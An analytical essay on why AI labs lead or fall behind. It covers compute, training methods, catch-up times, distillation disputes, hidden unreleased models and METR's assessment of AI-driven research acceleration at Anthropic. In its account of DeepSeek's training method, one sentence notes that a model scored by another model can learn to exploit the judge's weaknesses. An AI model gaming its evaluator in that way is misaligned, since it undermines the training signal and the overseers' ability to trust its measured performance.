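- **c** is training compute, which the researchers calculate as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. They estimate β at 0.79, so a model with ten times the compute gains 0.79 log-odds, enough to go from 50% to 69%.
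- **δ** is shared progress. It has one value for all models released in the same period, and the study has three periods of nine to twelve months.
- **ν** is the developer effect, or secret sauce. Each of ten major developers has one value for all its models throughout the study, and smaller developers are grouped by size.
- **ε** is whatever remains, such as a model's specialization or an unusually good or bad training run.

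Dividing any of these effects by β and raising 10 to that power gives the equivalent multiple of compute. Shared progress added 0.69 log-odds between the first period and the last, and β is 0.79, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute as one in late 2024 to get the same score.

Differences between developers explain 14–18% of the variation in performance in the study's main result, and up to 34% in some subsamples. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release period, one at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. A lab can therefore fall behind because one model turned out badly, even if its methods are as good as its rivals'.

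Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They compare the best model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, with the best of their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. By their figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, more than enough to account for the whole improvement.

Advantages specific to individual developers mattered more for small, low-compute models. The compute that major developers needed to score 15% on the exam fell by a factor of 50, and these advantages contributed about as much to the drop as shared progress did.

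### How solid is the frontier result?

Labs such as OpenAI don't publish how much compute they use, so the study relies on outside estimates for 16 models. It puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 arithmetic operations. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, an analysis of the same model, gives it ten times GPT-4's compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is about 2 × 10^26 operations, or one-nineteenth of the study's figure. The last column below uses the lower number in the equation and changes nothing else.

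| Source of the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Log-odds, as published | Log-odds, with less compute for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| The model itself | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +2.5 |

The lower estimate reduces compute's share of the gain from more than 100% to about 75%. It also removes most of the remarkable inefficiency that the published figures imply for GPT-4.5.

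Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 uncertain models and still found that compute was the main source of frontier progress. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, whose training compute they put at about 6 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10^24, about one-eighteenth as much. The study seems to have counted all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, but the model uses only a small part of them for each token, which probably explains the difference. With Epoch AI's figure, extra compute explains only about a quarter of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3. This calculation is rough, because correcting every model of this type would also change the equation's coefficients, but it means the repeated analysis only weakly supports the 80–90% figure.

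The study also leaves out reasoning models, because it has no data on the compute they use while answering. It therefore excludes the most important new method of the period. When the researchers added ten such models, including o1, frontier progress depended less on scale, but compute was still the largest factor.

Another problem is that each developer effect stays the same for the whole study. Suppose a lab finds a better training method and keeps it secret for six months, and then every rival adopts it. In the equation, the method's benefit during those six months would mostly count as a quirk of the lab's models (ε), and its benefit after that as shared progress (δ). But such a temporary advantage could put a lab in first place for a few months.

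### Growth is different from the gap

Even if compute explained all of the frontier's growth, it might explain none of the gap between first and second place. Suppose Alder and Birch, the hypothetical labs from earlier, both increase their compute a thousandfold, and Alder also has a secret method that has the same effect as doubling its compute. By the study's equation, each lab gains 2.4 log-odds, all from compute, and Alder stays 0.24 ahead throughout because of its method.

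The study's estimates for the top three labs are too uncertain to show which had the best methods. In the main regression, OpenAI was about 1.2 times as efficient as Anthropic and 1.7 times as efficient as Google. With only major developers included, Google came out slightly ahead of both.

Comparing individual models is a more direct test. The table uses Epoch AI's ECI scores from December 2025, and most of the compute estimates are also Epoch's. The compute estimates for o1 and GPT-4.5 are especially rough.

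| Model | Lab | Release | Training compute (10^24 operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Mar 2023 | 21 | 125.8 |
| o1 | OpenAI | Dec 2024 | about 40 | 142.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Jan 2025 | 4 | 139.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | Feb 2025 | about 210 | 137.2 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Jul 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Aug 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |

GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, scored 5 points below o1 despite using about five times as much compute. It was also worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI saw this as "a big disaster".

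xAI was OpenAI's closest rival when GPT-5 came out, and Grok 4 had used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5. Judging by compute alone, xAI should have been well ahead.

OpenAI's more recent gains came with a much smaller increase in compute. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, while GPT-5 used only about three times as much as GPT-4. Yet the two steps brought similar gains in METR's time horizon, which Epoch AI reports grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

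Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that competition influenced OpenAI's choice to use less compute. Applying the new training method to a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments, and Anthropic was already ahead in programming, so OpenAI trained a smaller model. At the time, Epoch AI expected labs to return to larger training runs once they had learned to scale the new method, so the 2025 pattern may not hold for later models.

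These comparisons cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A lab with more compute can try more ideas, so a lead that comes from a better method may still result from a larger compute budget.

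### Did reasoning models speed up progress in 2024?

The ECI frontier rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI found that date by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend, and April 8, 2024 fitted best. Growth in METR's time horizons also accelerated, by 40%, but in October 2024.

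The bend is fairly well supported. In 2,000 random resamples of the data, two lines did better than one in 80% or 90% of cases, depending on how strict the penalty for extra complexity was. The size of the acceleration is much less certain, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times.

Something other than reasoning models probably started the acceleration. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with their rise, but its confidence interval for the start date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

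Scores for models without reasoning training support the same conclusion. In Epoch AI's September 2026 edition, the best of these models improved by 6 points a year on average, compared with 14 points a year for the whole frontier since reasoning models arrived. But their best score barely moved in the year after GPT-4, from 126.2 to 126.5, and then rose by 11 points the following year, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Progress had therefore sped up even without reasoning training, though some of the later models may have benefited from it indirectly. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model partly on the outputs of a reasoning model.

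Reasoning training then raised the frontier further. In December 2024, o1 scored 7.5 points higher than the best model without this training, or about six months of progress at the new pace. The new method can explain much of OpenAI's lead that winter, but only part of the general acceleration.

### Why the same method can help a large lab more

Algorithmic progress means improvements that let a lab reach the same performance with less compute. An influential estimate is that these improvements made AI training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They removed recent improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less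 than a factor of ten.

They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about one-eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a low standard of performance, and about one twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute used in 2023 and could account for a total 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7.

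If this is right, a new method can widen the leader's advantage even if every lab learns it on the same day, because the lab with the most compute gains the most from it. A smaller lab may also miss a good idea that helps only at a scale it doesn't have the compute to test.

The evidence for this is still thin. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the conclusions require extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Mertens and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of extra compute had grown over time. Their estimate rose by about a quarter, but the increase was not statistically significant.

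Better data also makes training more efficient, but it isn't clearly a new method or more computing power. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with combinations of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. They warn against concluding that recipes matter little, because many changes to model design were meant to make much larger training runs possible, and small experiments can't measure that benefit. Careful data selection may also matter less for large models. But if data is as important as these results suggest, a lab can buy part of its lead. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

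### What a tenfold difference in compute is worth

Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary widely. The study behind the 22,000-fold figure implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a main estimate of 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a factor of 16 to 60 per year for 2023 to 2025, including gains from post-training. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50.

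Some of these studies also assume that all labs have equally good methods at any one time, which rules out leads that come from better methods. Ho acknowledges that correcting this assumption could lower the growth rate in one of his papers by as much as a factor of nine.

These rates give a rough idea of how long a lab with one-tenth of the leader's compute would need to reach the leader's current level if it had access to the same methods. It would need 25 months at a factor of 3 per year, 12 months at a factor of 10, and about 7 months at a factor of 60.

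Many Chinese and open-weight labs are in roughly this position. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined. It concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and notes that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed many of the most important methods. Yet most estimates put the best open-weight models only three to seven months behind. Labs with less compute have done better than all but the highest estimates of how fast efficiency improves would predict, probably in part because they can train on the leaders' outputs as well as copy their methods.

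## Are leads from new methods copied faster than leads from scale?

Leads from scale have not always lasted longer than leads from new methods. Rivals needed a year to match GPT-4, whose lead came largely from scale, but only four months to match the first model with OpenAI's new reasoning method. However, GPT-4.5 was a huge increase in scale and never led. Claude Mythos Preview was reportedly much larger than rival models, but another model matched its general capability after 16 days.

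The table uses scores from Epoch AI's July 2026 study, which differ slightly from the December 2025 edition, and scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview.

| Model | What was new | Release | First rival to match its ECI | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Much larger training run | Mar 14, 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, early Mar 2024 | 12 months |
| o1-preview | Reasoning training | Sep 12, 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, Jan 20, 2025 | 4 months |
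| o1 | Full version of the same model | Dec 17, 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mar 25, 2025 | 3 months |
| GPT-4.5 | Much larger training run | Feb 27, 2025 | Rivals were already ahead | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Reportedly a much larger model | Apr 7, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, Apr 23, 2026 | 16 days |

### Why GPT-4 was hard to match

OpenAI presented GPT-4 as a milestone in its effort to scale up deep learning (quoted in Willison, 2023). Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the model's greater size and larger training dataset seemed to be part of the reason for its accuracy, according to Fortune (2023).

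Outsiders can't check how much of GPT-4's lead came from scale. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. If GPT-4 also depended on an unpublished method, its long lead came partly from method.

Anthropic's first attempt to compete, Claude 2, used less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate. Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus on March 4, 2024, according to AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), though Epoch AI dates the model to February 29. Willison (2024), in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, noted that no other model had beaten GPT-4 so consistently since GPT-4's release, although the scores were Anthropic's own. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so OpenAI had the capability for about a year and a half before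 a rival released its equal.

Mistral and xAI took longer to match GPT-4's training compute than Anthropic took to match GPT-4's score. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Mistral reached that amount with a model announced in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release, and xAI passed it with a model announced a month later.

Soon afterwards, labs could match GPT-4 with less compute. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, released in March 2025, scored 5 points higher than GPT-4 with about a ninth of the training compute. According to scaling01, no open-weight model had more parameters than GPT-4 until Kimi K3 in July 2026. That comparison assumes GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure that is not in its technical report.

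### How o1's method spread

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI also published two charts in which o1's accuracy rises steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think.

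OpenAI's announcement of o1 did not explain how to build the model. OpenAI also hid the model's raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary, giving "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training their models on the reasoning.

Four other labs announced reasoning models within five and a half months:

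| Lab | Model | Announced | Days after o1-preview | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Dec 19, 2024 | 98 | 136.3 (January version) |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Jan 20, 2025 | 130 | 139.7 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Feb 17, 2025 | 158 | 139.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 24, 2025 | 165 | 141.8 |

All four models beat o1-preview (135.9), but none beat the full o1 (142.7), which OpenAI had released in December.

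OpenAI's o1-preview had only a small lead in general capability from the start. Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 40 days after o1-preview in October 2024, came within 1.5 points of it without any reasoning training. OpenAI gained a large lead only with the full o1.

A new method can spread quickly because a lab can add it to a model it already has. DeepSeek built R1 on the base model of DeepSeek-V3, which it had released 25 days earlier. By Epoch AI's estimates, R1's total training compute was only about 6% higher than V3's, but it scored almost 7 points more. To match a lead in scale by the same route, a lab has to gather the chips and train a new model from scratch.

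A lab that matched o1 was still behind OpenAI, which was already working on its next model, o3. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and released it on April 16, 2025. xAI's Grok 4 equaled o3's score on July 9, 2025, which was 12 weeks after o3's release but more than six months after its announcement. The longer figure is less certain because OpenAI may have improved o3 between announcing and releasing it.

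### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), including the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program scores each answer by fixed rules. It compares a mathematics answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. It also gives a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format.
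3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.
4. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely, with limits on how far the model can change.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignore the format reward. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets a result of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 8 answers were correct, the results would be +1 and −1, so a correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If all 16 were wrong, there would be no difference between them to learn from.

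PPO, an older algorithm, usually needs a second model of similar size to predict rewards. GRPO instead compares answers within a group, which saves memory and compute.

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, which learned from these rewards without human-written examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, trained it on selected good answers and other material, and applied reinforcement learning again.

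Guo and colleagues also reported a problem that could have slowed a follower. When another model judges the answers, the model in training can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of improving, so they used fixed rules to score answers on reasoning tasks. The expanded version of the paper adds details such as the learning rate and the size of each dataset, including 26,000 mathematics questions.

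DeepSeek released the weights of both models, so other labs could study and build on them directly. It did not release all of its training data. The *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mentions releasing only data samples.

### Two larger models with little or no lead

GPT-4.5's scale did not give it a lead. Epoch AI's July 2026 table puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^26 operations, 18 times GPT-4's and well above the earlier estimate of 2.1 × 10^26. It scored 137.6, 4 points below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three days earlier and trained with less than a tenth of the compute.

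GPT-4.5 did not clearly lead in scale either. Ten days before its release, xAI announced Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.5 × 10^26 operations to train, almost as many as GPT-4.5.

GPT-4.5's extra compute did bring an improvement of about 8 points over the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. But 25 days after GPT-4.5's release, DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 came within about half a point of it, with less than 1% of its compute. DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of a reasoning model, so a new method seems to have replaced some of the scale.

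Mythos Preview is harder to interpret because its size is unconfirmed. scaling01 repeats a rumor that it has 10 trillion parameters and cites estimates of about 3 trillion for GPT-5.5. If both figures are right, OpenAI matched Mythos Preview with a much smaller model. GPT-5.5 Pro's ECI score of 161.3 was close to scaling01's estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview, but the top of that estimate's range would put Mythos Preview almost 5 points ahead.

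OpenAI can't have copied Mythos Preview in 16 days, so it must have developed GPT-5.5 in parallel. The catch-up time therefore reflects how close the two labs already were, not how long it would take to copy a model of that size.

Mythos Preview had a clearer lead in cybersecurity, scoring 165 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index to GPT-5.5's 162. Part of the contrast with general capability comes from comparing different versions of GPT-5.5, because the standard version was also more than 2 points behind Mythos Preview in general capability.

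Real-world disclosures suggest that AI had become good at finding software flaws. Epoch AI reported that 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview to find flaws, but the count doesn't separate the model's discoveries from those of people or other models.

OpenAI had overtaken Mythos Preview in cybersecurity by the end of September, by which time GPT-6 Astra was out, so even this more specialized lead lasted less than six months. GPT-6 Astra scored 171 on the same index in October.

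### How rivals catch up

Published papers contributed less to the spread of reasoning models than the timing might suggest. Google announced its model a month before DeepSeek described R1, and xAI and Anthropic announced theirs four and five weeks after. All three labs had probably done most of their work by the time DeepSeek published.

Alibaba had more time to use DeepSeek's paper. Its Qwen3 model equaled R1's score in late April 2025, 99 days after R1 came out. DeepSeek had taken 130 days to pass o1-preview, without a published method or weights to work from. By this measure, DeepSeek's openness saved Alibaba at most about a month, but this is only one pair of cases, and Alibaba may have started before January.

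A lab can also learn that something is possible without learning how to do it. Rivals could see from OpenAI's charts that spending more on reinforcement learning would produce better models, which helps a lab choose between several expensive projects. The four labs' announcements came within ten weeks of each other, as one would expect if they had responded to the same news, but those dates are also consistent with the labs having worked on the idea before September. DeepSeek, for example, had introduced GRPO in an earlier paper, and researchers had known since 2022 that models give better answers when they write out intermediate steps.

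Staff who change jobs can carry unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI researchers, some of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic, the first lab to pass GPT-4. They left before OpenAI trained that model, so they could bring experience of scaling up models but not the details of GPT-4.

There is less sign of this for R1. The journal version lists new affiliations for contributors who had left DeepSeek: three universities, a high school and a trading firm, plus one person working as an independent researcher. None went to a rival lab, according to this list. But the list doesn't show whom DeepSeek had hired from elsewhere, or what its staff told people at other companies.

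### What labs have said about distillation

Distillation can transfer some abilities. DeepSeek trained smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on the outputs of its own R1 model, and Guo and colleagues report that the resulting models beat the versions Alibaba and Meta had tuned to follow instructions. DeepSeek did this openly, whereas the dispute is about labs that train on a rival's outputs without permission.

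American labs have made several accusations:

- OpenAI alleged in a memo to US lawmakers that DeepSeek had trained its systems on the outputs of American models, according to Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*.
- Google complained of attempts to extract Gemini's reasoning. One unnamed party allegedly sent the model more than 100,000 prompts.
- Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing distillation attempts to Chinese labs, according to scaling01.

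DeepSeek's paper partly answers OpenAI's allegation. It acknowledges that web pages in the training data contained many answers from OpenAI models, so V3's base model may have indirectly gained some of those models' knowledge. It says that DeepSeek trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not intentionally add OpenAI's outputs in the final stage of pre-training. This denial doesn't cover everything DeepSeek did after pre-training.

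The accusers have a commercial interest, and outsiders can't inspect the account records that would support their claims. The number of prompts also doesn't show how much a rival gained. A hundred thousand good answers could be useful, because DeepSeek needed only a few thousand examples to start R1's training. But R1-Zero reached nearly the same AIME score as R1 without those examples, so DeepSeek could teach most of this skill another way. OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning, so rivals couldn't simply collect it from ordinary use.

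scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the speed of progress. Since some time between August and October 2025, Chinese labs' scores on the Artificial Analysis index had been rising faster than American labs' scores, even though American labs had more compute. Distillation could explain this, but scaling01 admits that the method is weak and lists other explanations. Followers know which direction to take, the index tests skills that are easy to train for, and the comparison focuses on the two fastest-improving Chinese labs.

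News reports can also make copying look faster than it is. The Fast Company article cites Z.ai's GLM-5, released within a week of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, as an example of how quickly rivals respond, though it says there is no suggestion that GLM-5 borrowed from Opus. GLM-5 also scored 9 points lower than Opus 4.6 on the ECI, and lower than OpenAI's o3 had scored ten months earlier.

### Does compute take longer to match than ideas?

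Four other labs took three to five and a half months to adopt the reasoning method. The time needed to match a rival's compute varies far more, because it depends on a lab's money and access to chips. xAI increased its training compute almost twelvefold in the six months between Grok 2 and Grok 3. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, still used less than half as much compute as GPT-4 had used more than three years earlier.

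For many labs, compute takes longer to match than ideas. But a lead from scale doesn't necessarily last longer, because a rival can match the capability without matching the compute. V4 Pro, for example, scored 24 points more than GPT-4. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute. That may well be true over several years, but it doesn't mean that a lab with a larger model will keep its current lead for longer.

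GPT-4 is the only one of these cases in which scale seems to have brought a long lead, and it came first, when few labs could train a model of that size. By 2026, several rivals had large budgets and experienced teams, and they released new models every few weeks. Mythos Preview's shorter lead could be due more to that change than to any difference between scale and method.

The cases also can't be neatly sorted into leads from new methods and leads from scale. OpenAI may have used unpublished methods in GPT-4, o1 relied on a strong base model, and Anthropic may have improved Mythos Preview in ways besides making it larger. The cases are also all well-known models, and they probably leave out the methods that spread most slowly. If a lab has kept a useful method secret for two years, outsiders would see its high scores without knowing the reason.

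These four or five cases show that a much larger model does not always bring a lasting lead, but they are too few to estimate how long leads from scale or from new methods usually last, especially since reasoning training is the only clear example of a new method here. The closest comparison is between o1 and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released ten weeks apart against the same rivals. OpenAI held first place for 98 days with o1, which used the new method, but did not reach first place with GPT-4.5, which came from a much larger training run.

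## How much of the lead is hidden inside the labs?

The hidden part of the lead is large enough to change which lab is ahead. At least twice in 2026, Anthropic's best unreleased model was four to six points above its best public one, which is more than one lab's typical lead over the next. The other top labs also had unreleased models, so outsiders could not be sure of the order. AI now helps with the labs' own research, which could make hidden leads grow, but no lab had pulled away from its rivals by late 2026.

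### How release dates distort a gap

Leaderboards compare released models, but each lab builds its next model with the best one it has, released or not. Alder and Birch, the hypothetical labs from earlier, build equally good models in both cases below.

| | Alder finishes | Alder releases | Birch finishes | Birch releases | Apparent lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | January 1 | January 15 | January 1 | April 15 | 3 months | None |
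| Case 2 | May 1 | August 15 | August 1 | August 15 | None | 3 months |

The apparent lead is the real lead plus the follower's delay minus the leader's delay. In the first case that is 0 + 3.5 − 0.5 = 3 months, and in the second it is 3 + 0.5 − 3.5 = 0 months. In the second case, Alder's staff had three months to work with a model that Birch could not match.

Release dates can distort measurements of a single lab's progress in the same way. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* measures the improvement from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview over the two months between the release of Opus 4.6 and the announcement of Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, only 19 days after Opus 4.6 was released. Neither two months nor 19 days is the time it took to make the improvement, because Opus 4.6 must also have existed inside the company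 before its release.

### Known delays

Labs rarely give the date when staff first used a model. The table therefore starts from the earliest date known for each one.

| Model | Earliest known date | Limited outside access | General release | Known delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (training ended) | Testers, before release | March 14, 2023 | 7 months |
| o3 | December 20, 2024 (announced) | Unknown | April 16, 2025 | 117 days |
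| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 (staff use) | April 7 | June 9, as the newer Claude Fable 5 | 105 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Late July 2026 (in training) | Unknown | By September 5 | About 6 weeks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, 2026 (partners) | September 30 | October 13 | At least 13 days |

The delay for Mythos Preview consists of 42 days from staff use to the announcement and another 63 days until ordinary customers could use a model of its class. For Argon, Epoch AI gives only the dates of the partner and public releases, so the 13-day delay excludes all of Google's internal use.

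Astra's dates come from two sources. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how it uses AI in its own research, mentions training experiments on Astra-class models between July 20 and August 6. In a September 5 post quoted in the newsletter essay *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming product Codex, used the past tense to describe the period before Astra became generally available.

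On August 7, OpenAI found early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and moved work on the model to more secure systems. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analyzed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A lab that holds back its strongest model can therefore use most of the freed chips for other research.

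These delays are long enough to affect the ranking. If one top lab waits 15 weeks and another waits 6, the nine-week difference equals about 2.4 ECI points at the usual rate of 14 points a year. The median lead at release in 2024 and 2025 was just under 3 points.

### What was behind the tie in October 2026?

On October 23, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the ECI with 169 points, and both labs already had a better model.

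On September 8, days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem at once, using a model that OpenAI called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

In November, an assessment by METR, the evaluation group that measures time horizons, revealed unreleased Anthropic models. According to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report on the assessment, METR listed four of them. One dates from 2022, and Anthropic finished the other three between July and October 2026. The newest, which METR calls Model 4, scored 178.6 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5.

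Opus 5.5 scores 5.5 points higher on Anthropic's index than on Epoch AI's index, the ECI. If the same difference applies to Model 4, it would score about 173 on the ECI. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, scored 174, and Model 4 may have been an early version of it. Either way, Anthropic released a model of about that strength within weeks of finishing Model 4.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2 by November 17. The October tie was therefore a fair guide to the labs' positions in November, although both had moved on to newer models. The public ranking was less reliable earlier in the year because it left out Mythos Preview in April and Argon in late September.

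### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Hidden leads would matter more if a lab could use its best model to build the next one much faster. The most detailed evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

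Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. It adds that METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this kind of access "employee-like", but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

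The main public evidence is the AECI. Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, a 1.9-fold increase in pace. The 95% confidence interval for that increase is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

The result also depends on whose models the calculation includes. METR got 1.4 with models from all developers. It says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other labs do.

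Anthropic suggested in August that the higher scores might reflect a single jump, caused by new tools and tests, rather than a lasting change of pace. METR tested this by fitting both explanations to the scores of models up to Claude Mythos 5, then predicting the scores of four later models, three of them unreleased. The lasting-change explanation had an error of 1.9 points, compared with 3.9 for the single jump, and was more accurate in 81% of METR's random resamples.

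Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone are compatible with one large step at Mythos and no other change. An outsider who saw only those scores could have missed both the best models and the change in pace.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this very uncertain. It is confident that training compute was not growing faster than before. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration started. AI could not yet independently make major contributions to the most important parts of model training, though some researchers saw early signs of this.

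Staff estimates of their speed-up from AI are much higher than two times. 新智元 reports that in informal surveys, Anthropic staff put their speed-up at 1.3 to 1.4 times in spring 2025, about 5 times in June 2026 and about 12 times in October, when they were using Model 4. Individual estimates varied. One researcher told METR that getting from an idea to a working experiment took 80% less time, and another estimated an overall speed-up of three times.

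Counting code gives a rough lower bound on the gain in researchers' productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a METR researcher, calculates that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if each line is as useful as before (Kwa 2026). Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

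### What Anthropic kept out of the report

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it did this to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the central question. METR adds that much of the missing evidence was ambiguous, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it.

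If Anthropic's reason is correct, part of its advantage is knowledge that rivals lack, and comparing model scores cannot measure that knowledge directly.

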